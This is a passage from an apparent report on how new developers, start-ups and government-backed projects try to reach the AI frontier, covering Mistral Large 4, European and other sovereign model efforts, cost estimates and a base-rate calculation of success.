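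Mistral Large 2 passes narrowly. By Mistral's own figures, it scored 84.0% on MMLU, slightly below GPT-4's 86.4%, and passed because of better results in programming and mathematics. The ECI combines many tests, so it's a better guide than MMLU alone, but a stricter judge could reasonably leave Mistral out.

Over the next 19 months, Mistral's lag grew by about 13 months, to 17.8 months in February 2026, so its best model improved only as much as the frontier does in about six months.

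Part of the reason is that Mistral spent most of that time on smaller models for businesses. It didn't release Large 3 until December 2025, 17 months after Large 2. Mistral says it trained Large 3 from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which calculate about as fast as H100s. xAI had trained Grok-3 on a cluster of 100,000 chips almost a year earlier.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral released a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights three weeks later, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. The model has about a trillion parameters, of which roughly 50 billion are active. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that it scored 38 on version 4.3.2 of the Artificial Analysis index. That made it the best model from outside the United States and China, but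 at least five Chinese open-weight models scored higher:

| Model | Score | Cost per test task |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | 46 | $0.13 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 45 | $2.01 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 44 | $2.00 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | 42 | $0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39 | $0.27 |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | 38 | $1.13 |

Large 4 probably fails the six-month test. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was between four and five and a half months behind on the ECI when it came out in July, so the leaders had reached its level by early March. Large 4 is weaker than K3 and came out in October, which puts it at least seven months behind. It is clearly better than Xiaomi's April model, whose level the leaders had reached in November 2025, so it is probably no more than 11 months behind. This comparison mixes two indices. On the Artificial Analysis index alone, K3's lag was much shorter, and Large 4 could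 be as little as four months behind.

Mistral was still training the model when it released the preview, but the extra weeks changed its score very little. On Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* page, which uses the newer version 5.0.1 of the index, the finished model scores 26 and the preview 25. However, the finished model takes 20 minutes per task instead of 40. Mistral's next best model on the page, Medium 3.5, scores only 5, so Large 4 is a big improvement.

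Mistral used 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips for roughly two months, or about 5.5 million chip-hours. Such a chip peaks at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, so at 40% of peak speed the total is

5.5 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about the same as GPT-4 in 2023 and Epoch AI's estimate for Mistral Large 2. If both Mistral figures are right, the company's largest training runs hardly grew in two years, while the largest known run in the world grew tenfold. Pierre Stock, who works on the models at Mistral, says Chinese competitors use two to three times as many chips, according to Punto Informatico's *Mistral Large 4, il modello AI con cui l'Europa sfida USA*.

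Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026, in a round that Samsung led, at a valuation of €21 billion. Mistral calls this the largest equity round ever for a European technology company. The €3 billion would pay for about one month of Anthropic's computing at its late-2026 rate.

### State-backed projects compared

Mistral has mostly lived on private money. In the other main projects, a government chose the developer, supplied the chips or did both.

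| Project | Start | Main resources | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon (UAE) | First large model in 2023 | State research institute, up to 4,096 A100 chips | 180 billion parameters, September 2023 |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | December 2023 | Public supercomputer, up to 4,096 chips | 70 billion parameters, September 2025 |
| Sarvam (India) | Chosen in April 2025 | 4,096 H100 chips for six months | 105 billion parameters, February 2026 |
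| South Korea's competition | Five teams chosen in August 2025 | State-funded chips and data | First models judged in January 2026 |
| EUROPA (EU) | Contest opened in February 2026, won in June | Up to 2.5% of the EU's supercomputers for a year | Over 400 billion parameters planned |
| Lumen Sovereign (Britain) | Cosine chosen under a £500 million programme | Time on the Isambard-AI supercomputer | Due by the end of 2026 |

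The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi came closest to the leaders' scale at the time. It trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

This is slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3 fifteen months later. But Falcon 180B scored about 70% on MMLU, 16 points below GPT-4, which was then six months old. The institute's later Falcon models were much smaller. Another Emirati team, at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI, released a reasoning model called K2 Think in September 2025. The team built it on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, so it doesn't count as an entry. The university has since pretrained a 70-billion-parameter model of its own, which is still small by frontier standards.

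Apertus is a starker example. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre trained it on 15 trillion tokens, using about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice V3's total. They compared it with Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which were then more than a year old, and it performed far below V3. The team chose to follow extra restrictions, such as respecting website owners' requests not to use their text, even for text collected earlier. It also published its data and training methods in full. Either project's compute would have been enough for a model close to the frontier in late 2024 if its developers had had DeepSeek's methods and goal.

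India gave Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, more compute than it seems to have needed. At 40% of peak speed, 4,096 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) in six months. Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model has only around 10 billion active parameters, so using even 10^25 FLOP to train it would have required about 170 trillion tokens, far more than any developer has reported using. Sarvam promotes the model mainly for its ability to work in 22 Indian languages.

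South Korea has the most explicit frontier goal. Its science ministry wants models that perform at least 95% as well as the leading foreign ones, and it planned to eliminate competing teams about every six months. In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver had used an image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen, which the ministry didn't accept as independent work. The best of the remaining models, LG's K-EXAONE, scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index that month, compared with 41 for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, probably on the same version of the index. LG was therefore well outside the frontier group, although its researchers had been training large models since 2021.

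Japan began subsidising computing power for its AI developers in February 2024, and Preferred Networks, a Tokyo start-up, used some of it to train a 100-billion-parameter model. Japanese newspapers reported in December 2025 that the government planned to spend about 1 trillion yen over five years on a much larger effort with SoftBank and Preferred Networks. *Against Comparative Advantage*, by the blogger featuresandtargets, lists Japan's National Foundation Model Initiative alongside a German counterpart and HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state AI company, whose first public product was an Arabic chatbot.

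### EUROPA and Cosine

The European Commission opened its Frontier AI Grand Challenge in February 2026 and chose the EUROPA consortium as the sole winner on 19 June. The Brussels Times reports that the consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, will build an openly available model with more than 400 billion parameters for all 24 official EU languages. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it would show that Europe "can match the best".

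The size of the model is no evidence of that, since Meituan's LongCat-2.0 had four times as many parameters and still wasn't near the frontier. Compute is a better guide. According to aicentral, in *Sovereign Compute*, a newsletter, the prize is up to 2.5% of the capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's network of 12 public supercomputers. The largest of them, Jupiter in Germany, has about 24,000 chips. If the whole network is equivalent to 60,000 H100s, which is a rough guess, the prize is 1,500 of them for a year:

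1,500 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP

EUROPA could then train a model of about GPT-4's scale if it used every hour for one run and made no mistakes. The newsletter also claims that no private European company has matched this capacity. That is almost certainly wrong, because Mistral used 3,800 chips for Large 4, and 2.5% of the network would equal that only if the network had about 150,000 chips.

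Domyn was still preparing to train the model when EuroHPC ordered a new supercomputer, LUMI-AI, according to Finance.ua's *ЄС витратить $449 млн на новий суперкомп’ютер для ШІ*, which relays a Reuters report. LUMI-AI should start operating in the second half of 2027, probably too late for EUROPA's first year.

Cosine, a London start-up founded in 2023, calls Lumen Sovereign Britain's first "sovereign frontier AI model". Tech.eu reports that Cosine will train the model from scratch on Isambard-AI, using data it assembled itself. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Even if Cosine had the entire machine for three months, it could perform only about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, and it has to share the machine with other users.

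BT, NatWest, BAE Systems and other large organisations have signed memoranda of understanding to help design Cosine's Lumen Sovereign. These are not orders. The intended uses, which include money-laundering checks and legal review, suggest that Cosine is building a good specialised model for customers who can't send their data to an American company. Such a model doesn't need to match the best general-purpose model.

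### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative in Paris, with the European Commission's support. The initiative will set up a non-profit laboratory, which the organisers expect to open in the second quarter of 2027.

Libnanews, which has the fullest account, reports that the first phase will have more than €1 billion in resources. Private partners have promised €800 million of this over five years, in money, computing time and engineering help. The American chip maker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group, are founding partners. Nobody has said how much each will contribute or how much cash the laboratory will receive.

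The seven governments are also considering giving the laboratory 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, on public machines. A year has 8,760 hours, so this is the same as

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400 chips running all year

At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is about what an H100 manages, the yearly total is

10^8 × 3,600 × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP

This is about 40 times the compute DeepSeek used for V3, but only a third of what xAI used for Grok-3. The laboratory will also divide the hours among all its projects. If its largest project got a tenth of them, it would have 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP a year, less than GPT-4's total. Many of Europe's public machines have older chips such as the A100, which does only about a third as much computation per hour as an H100. A large training run also needs thousands of chips in one place, and Libnanews notes that the founders haven't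 said which sites would provide the hours.

The initiative doesn't seem to be aimed at frontier language models. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes a laboratory for "frontier AI models", and Hürriyet Daily News (2026) describes a scheme to foster start-ups. The more detailed reports describe a broader research agenda. Libnanews lists models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation and tools for science, and Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* also says that the laboratory should go beyond today's large language models. The laboratory's future directors will choose the first programmes, so this could change, but for now it is a research institute and shouldn't count as an attempt to enter.

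### Europe's larger computing plans

The EU is also planning up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres for training and running models. According to E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*, four would have 25,000 to 75,000 chips each and three would have 40,000 to 100,000 each. All seven together would have 220,000 to 600,000 chips.

A site with 100,000 chips could train a model on Grok-3's scale in about four months, and faster with newer chips. But the Commission does not expect to choose the winners until early 2027, and ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that operations should start within 18 months. On that schedule, the first site would open around the middle of 2028 at the earliest, almost four years after xAI's cluster in Memphis. Universities, public bodies and companies of all sizes would share the site.

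The headline sums can also include private pledges and money already committed. The EU and its member states will put up to €10 billion into the gigafactories, a third of the roughly €30 billion total. *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* (Warso, 2026) shows that the Commission often assembles such totals from money it has already committed. In April 2026 the Commission celebrated €1 billion in funding calls for AI, the same amount it had promised in 2018 to invest every year. Of the €200 billion it announced in February 2025, private investors had pledged €150 billion, and some of them might have invested in European AI anyway.

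### Languages, security and independence

Judging all of these projects by how close they come to the frontier would be unfair, because a government that wants its public services to work in Latvian or Tamil needs a model that is good at that language. Latvia's Tilde, for example, built an open 30-billion-parameter model in 2 million GPU-hours, according to *Europe Expands Push for AI Sovereignty With Major Investments*. That is 2% of the annual GPU-hours that the seven governments are considering. The right test for such a model is whether it beats the leading American and Chinese models in Latvian. Most capability indices don't measure this. Some local models would probably fail the test, because the leading models have become good at many languages too.

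Security is another goal. A bank or an army may need a model that runs on its own machines, sends no data abroad and doesn't refuse security tasks. In a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, Mistral Large 4 scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 1% and 0% because they declined the tasks. Lample told Journal du Net that some of Mistral's customers can't use closed models to defend themselves because they have little or no access to them. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro beats Large 4 by 56 to 50 on Artificial Analysis' combined cyber score, but a French ministry may well prefer a slightly weaker French model to a Chinese one.

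Independence means that nobody else can cut off access. Publishing a model's weights achieves much of this, as Stock argues, because nobody can withdraw the copies already on the internet. This also protects countries that didn't build the model. But a developer still needs chips to build the next one. Mistral and Cosine both depend on Nvidia, and the European initiative has AMD as a founding partner. Ownership can also change. Germany had hoped Aleph Alpha would be its national champion, but the Canadian company Cohere bought it in April 2026.

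### What a frontier project would cost

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, has made the most detailed public estimate of what a real government-backed attempt to build a frontier model would need. He wrote it in June 2026, just after the United States used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5. Leicht argues that a country's only safe option is to have its own frontier model if the best models matter enough for its security and economy and it can't rely on the American government to share them. He thinks no middle power (a country with real resources but far behind the United States and China) could build one alone.

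His plan starts with the EU, Canada and Australia, and leaves the door open to Britain, Japan and South Korea. The governments would pay for most of it but would let a company run it, with a small group of famous researchers in charge. He puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, in data centres | 275–300 |
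| Energy subsidies and other payments to keep voters and regions on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying about half of the coalition's existing AI companies | 25 |
| Computing power until the new data centres open | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to American coding agents | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht says he isn't an expert on chips and claims only to have the right order of magnitude. His figure for chips looks plausible. Four years of computing at Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026 would cost almost $160 billion, even without further growth. All seven gigafactories at their maximum size would provide a fifth of the chips he wants. Even if the European Future AI Initiative spent its whole first billion euros in one year, that would be about 1% of the yearly budget in Leicht's plan.

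Yet DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI all came near the frontier for a small fraction of $500 billion. Leicht answers that the cost of a final training run is misleading, because developers also need compute for experiments and for the AI agents that now do much of their programming. This explains well why staying at the frontier costs so much, but it is less convincing as an estimate of the cost of getting within six months of the frontier once, which is all that counts as entry in this report.

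Leicht expects a first model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the first data centres opening, and a true frontier model about two years after launch if things go well. The fastest start-ups took 15 to 23 months, so two years is conceivable. But those start-ups had a few founders and investors who could make decisions quickly, while Leicht's two years begin only after several governments have agreed on a budget of hundreds of billions.

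The United States could also stop the project by refusing to sell it chips. Leicht proposes responding with a threat to withhold what American chip makers need, above all the Dutch company ASML's machines for producing advanced chips. He calls this a highly risky bet. American AI companies could also deny the project access to their coding agents, which would slow its engineers down from the first day.

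In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht guesses that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion, or 20%, to a coalition's budget. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, says the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold each year. If the whole budget grew that fast, a six-month delay would add more than $400 billion. The two figures probably measure different things, because a coalition would buy its data centres once and use them for several models.

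Leicht himself thinks the project probably won't happen. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has mentioned a similar sum, at least €500 billion, but for "tech sovereignty" as a whole. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission still has to propose how to finance it, and that EU leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027.

### Following the leaders, or securing access

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by Oxford's AI governance researchers, is more optimistic than Leicht. It accepts that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. But it argues that mid-sized economies could still build competitive models by pooling their existing and planned computing power, although they would probably need to invest much more to keep up afterwards, roughly as Mistral did. Pooling would be difficult because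 the EU's 5% belongs to many different owners, who use it for other things.

A country could instead aim to stay several months behind the leaders, for a small fraction of the cost. Mistral trained Large 4 on about one eight-hundredth of the chips in Leicht's plan. Leicht thinks this is a bad strategy whether or not the United States restricts its best models. If it does, followers can no longer study those models or train on their answers, and they fall further behind. If it doesn't, a country can simply buy access.

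This argument leaves out intermediate cases, in which the United States might restrict only some uses, raise prices, or cut off access for a few weeks. A decent domestic model would be worth having in those cases even if it were eight months old. Leicht also concedes in the interview that a lag of a few months may not matter much in industry for now, because a new product can take 24 months to reach the market. The stronger objection to a domestic follower is that anyone can already download Chinese models that are better than Large 4. A European government that funded another follower would mainly be paying for a model it could trust and for the skill to build the next one.

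The US government might not welcome a successful follower either. On an 80,000 Hours podcast, Leicht points out that a company that stayed reliably four months behind and gave its models away would undercut American developers and make dangerous capabilities available to everyone soon after they appeared.

Other writers would spend the money differently. Brookings argues that scattered national projects costing a few billion dollars each are unlikely to change much, and that middle powers should focus on critical and regulated uses where control matters more than cost. Chatham House recommends trading specialised capabilities for guaranteed long-term access to the leaders' models or chips. Leicht would choose a similar arrangement over his own moonshot, with allied countries supplying data centres and advanced manufacturing to the American industry. The UAE has gone far in this direction,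 agreeing in May 2025 to host a huge data-centre campus for American companies, including OpenAI.

The case for building anyway rests partly on history. featuresandtargets compares sovereign AI with POSCO, the South Korean steel maker. South Korea seemed to have no natural advantage in steel, but in 1981 the World Bank called POSCO the world's most efficient producer. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because steelmaking changed slowly enough for POSCO to spend years learning to do what its competitors already did. An AI developer that took that long would be matching a model several generations old.

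In a reply to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj tries to combine the options by proposing that middle powers first pool their control over supplies such as ASML's machines and South Korean memory chips, use it to negotiate access to American models, and build their own only if that fails. As guywj admits, ASML has given the Netherlands almost no leverage so far, because the United States can retaliate in trade and defence. A coalition might do better, or the United States might win its members over one by one, which is also the main danger to Leicht's project. But if the coalition broke up over access, it would do so before its members had spent $500 billion.

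## Failed and unfinished attempts, and the base rate they give

Of 19 serious attempts to reach the frontier, about one in six succeeded within two years and three in ten within three. These are this report's own estimates, based on very few cases. The rates are much lower than you would expect from the successful companies alone, because they also count companies that gave up and projects that haven't finished. In 2024 alone, five well-funded start-ups gave up trying to reach the frontier: Inflection AI, Adept, Character.AI, Aleph Alpha and 01.AI.

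### Inflection AI

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in early 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. CNBC reported on the new company on 8 March 2022, according to the encyclopedia article *Inflection AI*. The founders' announcement, published by the investment firm Greylock, described a consumer products company, but the company soon became more ambitious. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023) called its new model the second most capable in the world and invited engineers to help the company scale up another hundredfold.

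Inflection trained Inflection-2 on 5,000 H100 chips with about 10^25 FLOP. It planned to train its next models on a cluster of 22,000, more than xAI used for Grok-2 in 2024. But Inflection-2 was weaker than GPT-4, which was already eight months old, so it fails the six-month capability test.

Inflection-2.5 came closer in March 2024. Inflection said the model approached GPT-4's performance with 40% of the training compute. If that claim was right, the programmer Simon Willison put the model in the same class as GPT-4 (Willison 2024). But GPT-4 was almost a year old by then, and Inflection's claim implies that its model was still slightly worse, so Inflection-2.5 narrowly fails too.

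Twelve days later, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's 70 staff. Inflection had raised more than $1.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Inflection AI Plans Pivot After Most Employees Go to Microsoft* (2024). Verdict reports that Microsoft agreed to pay $620 million to license the models and another $30 million connected with hiring the staff. Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* (2024) presented the change as a move towards custom models for businesses, but Suleyman told Bloomberg that the company hadn't found an effective business model. By March 2025, according to Tech Brew (2025), the new chief executive had said in interviews that Inflection no longer focused on next-generation frontier models.

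Inflection had raised more money than Mistral had raised by July 2024, when Mistral passed the test. Inflection could probably have passed too if it had kept its team and finished its cluster. But its investors would have had to pay for several more rounds of training without knowing how the company would make money.

### Adept and Character.AI

Adept announced itself on 26 April 2022 as a laboratory "building general intelligence". Its chief executive, David Luan, had been a vice-president at OpenAI. *A Human-Centric Path to AGI* (Motamedi, 2022) announced a first investment of $65 million, and Adept raised another $350 million in March 2023. *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (Reuters, 2024) puts the total at more than $410 million.

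Adept planned to reach general intelligence through agents, programs that operate other software on a user's behalf. It released its last big model, Fuyu-Heavy, in January 2024 and described it as designed specifically for agents. There is no good evidence that it was near the frontier as a general-purpose model.

Amazon hired Luan, four other Adept co-founders and some of the staff in June 2024, 26 months after Adept was announced. GeekWire reports that about 20 of roughly 100 employees stayed at Adept. The company said that continuing to pursue both general intelligence and an agent product would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money for foundation models.

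Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, stopped for a similar reason. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left Google in 2021, and the company raised $150 million in 2023. In August 2024 both men returned to Google with about 30 researchers. *Big AI thins out the competition as startups quit the race* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that Character.AI then gave up building language models because competing had become "insanely expensive". The interim chief executive said that even a start-up with a very large budget could hardly afford to train frontier models.

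### Aleph Alpha

Aleph Alpha took longer to stop than Inflection and probably never came as close to the frontier. Veterans of Apple and Deloitte founded it in Heidelberg in 2019, and it released its Luminous model in April 2022. After ChatGPT came out that November, German politicians and newspapers treated the company as Europe's answer to OpenAI, though it had only about 60 employees.

In November 2023 Aleph Alpha announced that it had raised more than $500 million. *This German startup is Europe's best hope for developing AI advancement* (Bergen, 2024) shows that this figure was misleading. Only €110 million was equity. Another €300 million was a research grant from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, spread over ten years, and the rest was revenue guarantees. If paid evenly, the grant comes to €30 million a year, which is far too little to keep up with the leaders. Mistral raised €385 million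 in December 2023.

Aleph Alpha's own sales couldn't fill the gap. It had projected €5.9 million for 2023 and took in less than €1 million. In late August 2024 it made PhariaAI, software for running anyone's models, its main product and stopped trying to outperform OpenAI or Meta. The new models it released with PhariaAI had only 7 billion parameters. Jonas Andrulis, the founder, told Bergen that having a European language model wasn't enough of a business to justify the investment. People close to the company also blamed slow decisions and the pressure of being a national champion.

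Aleph Alpha's position worsened after it changed course. heise online's *Upheaval at Aleph Alpha* reports a valuation of about half a billion euros, compared with almost 12 billion for Mistral. Andrulis lost the chief executive role, and in April 2026 Cohere agreed to take over the company. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* reports that the deal valued the combined business at about $20 billion. Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* (2026) says the deal still needed approval from shareholders and authorities when it was announced.

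### 01.AI

Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China, founded 01.AI in Beijing in 2023. Osawa and Yang report in *Chinese VC and AI Founder Predicts Shakeout in China’s AI Sector* that it raised money at a $1 billion valuation within its first year. Lee wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, and to make 01.AI the Microsoft of the AGI era.

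The company released Yi-Large in May 2024 and had planned a bigger model, Yi-X-Large. Lee dropped that plan within weeks, according to Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025). His team built the cheaper Yi-Lightning instead and released it in October. Epoch AI puts Yi-Lightning's training compute just under 10^25 FLOP. Lee said that the best American models performed better, but that doesn't show how many months behind Yi-Lightning was.

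In mid-December 2024, 01.AI told its pretraining and infrastructure teams that they would be moving. TechNode (2025) repeats a Chinese report that the company laid off both teams and that Alibaba then made them offers. But Yicai Global's *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report His 01.AI Startup Plans to Sell Pre-Training Team* cites sources who said Alibaba had agreed a price for about 60 people. Lee denied any sale and said that most of the two teams had joined a joint laboratory with Alibaba. In KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*, he says that 01.AI would not train a model larger than Yi-Lightning. The company had stopped trying to train frontier-scale models about 18 months after starting.

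Lee gave the fullest explanation of the five. He estimated that 5,000 to 10,000 chips would cost $200–300 million a year, roughly 14 to 21 times 01.AI's 2024 revenue of a little over $14 million. He also thought that extra compute was bringing smaller gains, and that only large companies could afford to continue.

The last claim was wrong as a general rule. DeepSeek released V3 in the same month that 01.AI broke up its teams, and Moonshot and Z.ai reached the frontier later. The claim may still have been right for 01.AI, which rented its chips and had no hedge fund to finance it. Lee also said that no company should insist on pretraining if its results are no better than those of free open models. The Decoder later reported that 01.AI had switched entirely to DeepSeek's models.

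### What the five exits have in common

All five companies cited the cost of training or the lack of a profitable business. Those explanations are plausible, but companies that give up have a reason to blame the price of chips rather than their own models. Adept, for example, had spent 21 months and raised more than $400 million by the time it released Fuyu-Heavy, whose results may have made further fundraising harder.

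Much of the staff at four of the five start-ups moved to Microsoft, Amazon, Google or Alibaba, which are much larger. The start-ups failed as new entrants, but their researchers could keep training large models with the bigger companies' money. A start-up's team can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a competitor, so some exits may reflect a good offer more than a lack of progress.

### Which attempts count

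An attempt counts here if a new entrant publicly aimed, at some point since January 2021, to build a general-purpose model among the best in the world, and had at least $100 million or a government mandate to build one. A government competition counts as one attempt however many teams take part.

The five exits, the five successful start-ups and Mistral all meet the rule. DeepSeek qualifies because its 10,000 A100 chips alone must have cost around $100 million. Cohere, the Canadian company taking over Aleph Alpha, also counts. It was founded in 2019 (Fortune, 2026), and the announcement of the deal mentions "next-generation frontier models", but there is no good evidence that Cohere has passed the capability test.

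Among established companies, Xiaomi, Meituan, Amazon and Microsoft count as new entrants that tried to reach the frontier. Xiaomi and Meituan are less clear cases because they mainly want models for their own products, but both have built general-purpose models and compared them with the leading ones. The base rate excludes Bloomberg, Aramco and Xiaohongshu because they never clearly tried to reach the frontier. It also excludes Meta, which was restarting an earlier effort, and Cursor, which started from Moonshot's weights.

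The UAE's Falcon, South Korea's competition and the EU's EUROPA are the three national projects that count as attempts at a frontier-scale model. Switzerland's Apertus and India's Sarvam had other aims, and Cosine's British model seems to be for specialised uses. The European Future AI Initiative hasn't opened its laboratory yet.

### The 19 attempts

The table counts time from founding for start-ups, and from the formation of a team or a public announcement for everyone else. Companies founded in 2019 have an assumed start date of mid-2019. Unfinished attempts are counted up to 4 December 2026 and treated as censored.

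| Organisation | Start | Frontier-scale model, exit or end of count | Months | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUROPA | June 2026 | December 2026 | 6 | Unfinished |
| Mistral | April 2023 | July 2024 | 15 | Succeeded |
| South Korea's competition | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 | Unfinished |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | December 2024 | 17 | Succeeded |
| 01.AI | Mid-2023 | December 2024 | 18 | Gave up |
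| xAI | March 2023 | February 2025 | 23 | Succeeded |
| Inflection AI | March 2022 | March 2024 | 24 | Gave up |
| Adept | April 2022 | June 2024 | 26 | Gave up |
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | July 2023 | 30 | Succeeded |
| Character.AI | Late 2021 | August 2024 | 33 | Gave up |
| Microsoft | March 2024 | December 2026 | 33 | Unfinished |
| Xiaomi | April 2023 | April 2026 | 36 | Succeeded |
| Moonshot | March 2023 | April 2026 | 37 | Succeeded |
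| Meituan | June 2023 | December 2026 | 42 | Unfinished |
| Amazon | April 2023 | December 2026 | 44 | Unfinished |
| Falcon (UAE) | Early 2023 | December 2026 | 46 | Unfinished |
| Aleph Alpha | 2019 | August 2024 | 62 | Gave up |
| Z.ai | 2019 | June 2026 | 84 | Succeeded |
| Cohere | 2019 | December 2026 | 90 | Unfinished |

Some of these outcomes are uncertain. The table lists Amazon and Microsoft as not having passed, but the evidence on them is reliable only up to July 2026. The Falcon team has moved to much smaller models and may have given up on frontier-scale training, although it hasn't announced that.

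### The calculation

Seven attempts succeeded, after 15, 17, 23, 30, 36, 37 and 84 months. The median is 30 months.

The simplest way to estimate the chance of success is to leave out the attempts that haven't had enough time. South Korea's competition and EUROPA are less than 24 months old. Of the other 17 attempts, three succeeded within 24 months:

3 ÷ 17 ≈ 18%

Microsoft hasn't had 36 months either. Of the 16 attempts that have, five succeeded in that time:

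5 ÷ 16 ≈ 31%

The survival estimate uses the younger attempts as well, sharing out their weights when their records end. Each of the 19 starts with about 5.3%, and one that gives up keeps its weight but adds nothing to the total. Up to month 36, the total changes as follows:

| Month | Event | Weight of each attempt still running | Total succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | EUROPA's record ends | 5.6% | 0% |
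| 15 | Mistral succeeds | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 16 | South Korea's record ends | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| 17 | DeepSeek succeeds | 5.9% | 11.5% |
| 23 | xAI succeeds | 5.9% | 17.4% |
| 30 | Anthropic succeeds | 5.9% | 23.3% |
| 33 | Microsoft's record ends | 6.6% | 23.3% |
| 36 | Xiaomi succeeds | 6.6% | 29.9% |

The result is 17% within 24 months and 30% within 36. Adjusting for censoring barely changes the simple shares because most of the unfinished attempts have already run for more than three years.

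The uncertainty from the small sample matters much more. Conventional 95% intervals around the simple shares run from 4% to 43% for 24 months and from 11% to 59% for 36 months. The sample is therefore large enough to rule out that most well-funded attempts succeed within two years, but too small to distinguish a 10% chance from a 30% one.

Start-ups did better than the rest. Of the 12 in the table, counting Mistral, four succeeded within 36 months and six have succeeded so far. Of the seven established companies and government projects, only Xiaomi succeeded, and it took the full 36 months. However, two of those seven are very new, and several had less reason to hurry than a start-up with only one business.

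### Other starting dates and other tests

Counting instead from the first public sign of a large model project barely changes the estimates for 24 and 36 months, because no success moves across either cutoff. The median time among successes does fall to 26 months. For xAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, the first public sign is the announcement of the company or laboratory. For Z.ai and Aleph Alpha, it is their first large models in 2022, and for Meituan, it is the spending it announced in March 2025. The other starting dates stay the same.

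A compute test changes the result more. The main source for it is Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, which ends around mid-2025, so this version of the count has to end in June 2025 too. Adding later models such as LongCat-2.0 would bias it upwards unless one also checked every other company for the same period. South Korea's competition and EUROPA hadn't started by then, which leaves 17 attempts. Five passed:

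- Mistral after 10 months, with its first Large model
- xAI after 17, with Grok-2
- Inflection after 20, with Inflection-2
- Anthropic after 37
- Z.ai after about 55

By this test, Inflection is a success and DeepSeek is not. Only Mistral and xAI pass both tests within 24 months.

The last two versions in the table use the capability test again but change the doubtful judgements. The strict version counts Mistral and Xiaomi as unfinished. The generous version counts Grok-2, the first Claude, Kimi K2.5, Yi-Lightning, Inflection-2.5 and LongCat-2.5 as passes.

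| Version of the count | Median among successes (months) | Succeeded within 24 months | Succeeded within 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main count | 30 | 17% | 30% |
| From the first public sign | 26 | 17% | 31% |
| 10^25 FLOP, up to June 2025 | 20 | 18% | 18% |
| Strict | 30 | 12% | 18% |
| Generous | 25 | 29% | 48% |

The 36-month compute estimate is especially fragile. Extending the window by one month would raise it from 18% to 32%, because Anthropic passed in month 37, when few attempts were still under observation.

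The rate is much lower with a higher threshold. Of the 15 attempts with 24 months of data, only xAI's would have passed 10^26 FLOP in time, which is 7%. But that threshold will also get easier to reach, since Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a median projection of about 30 models above it by the start of 2027.

### What could make the estimates wrong

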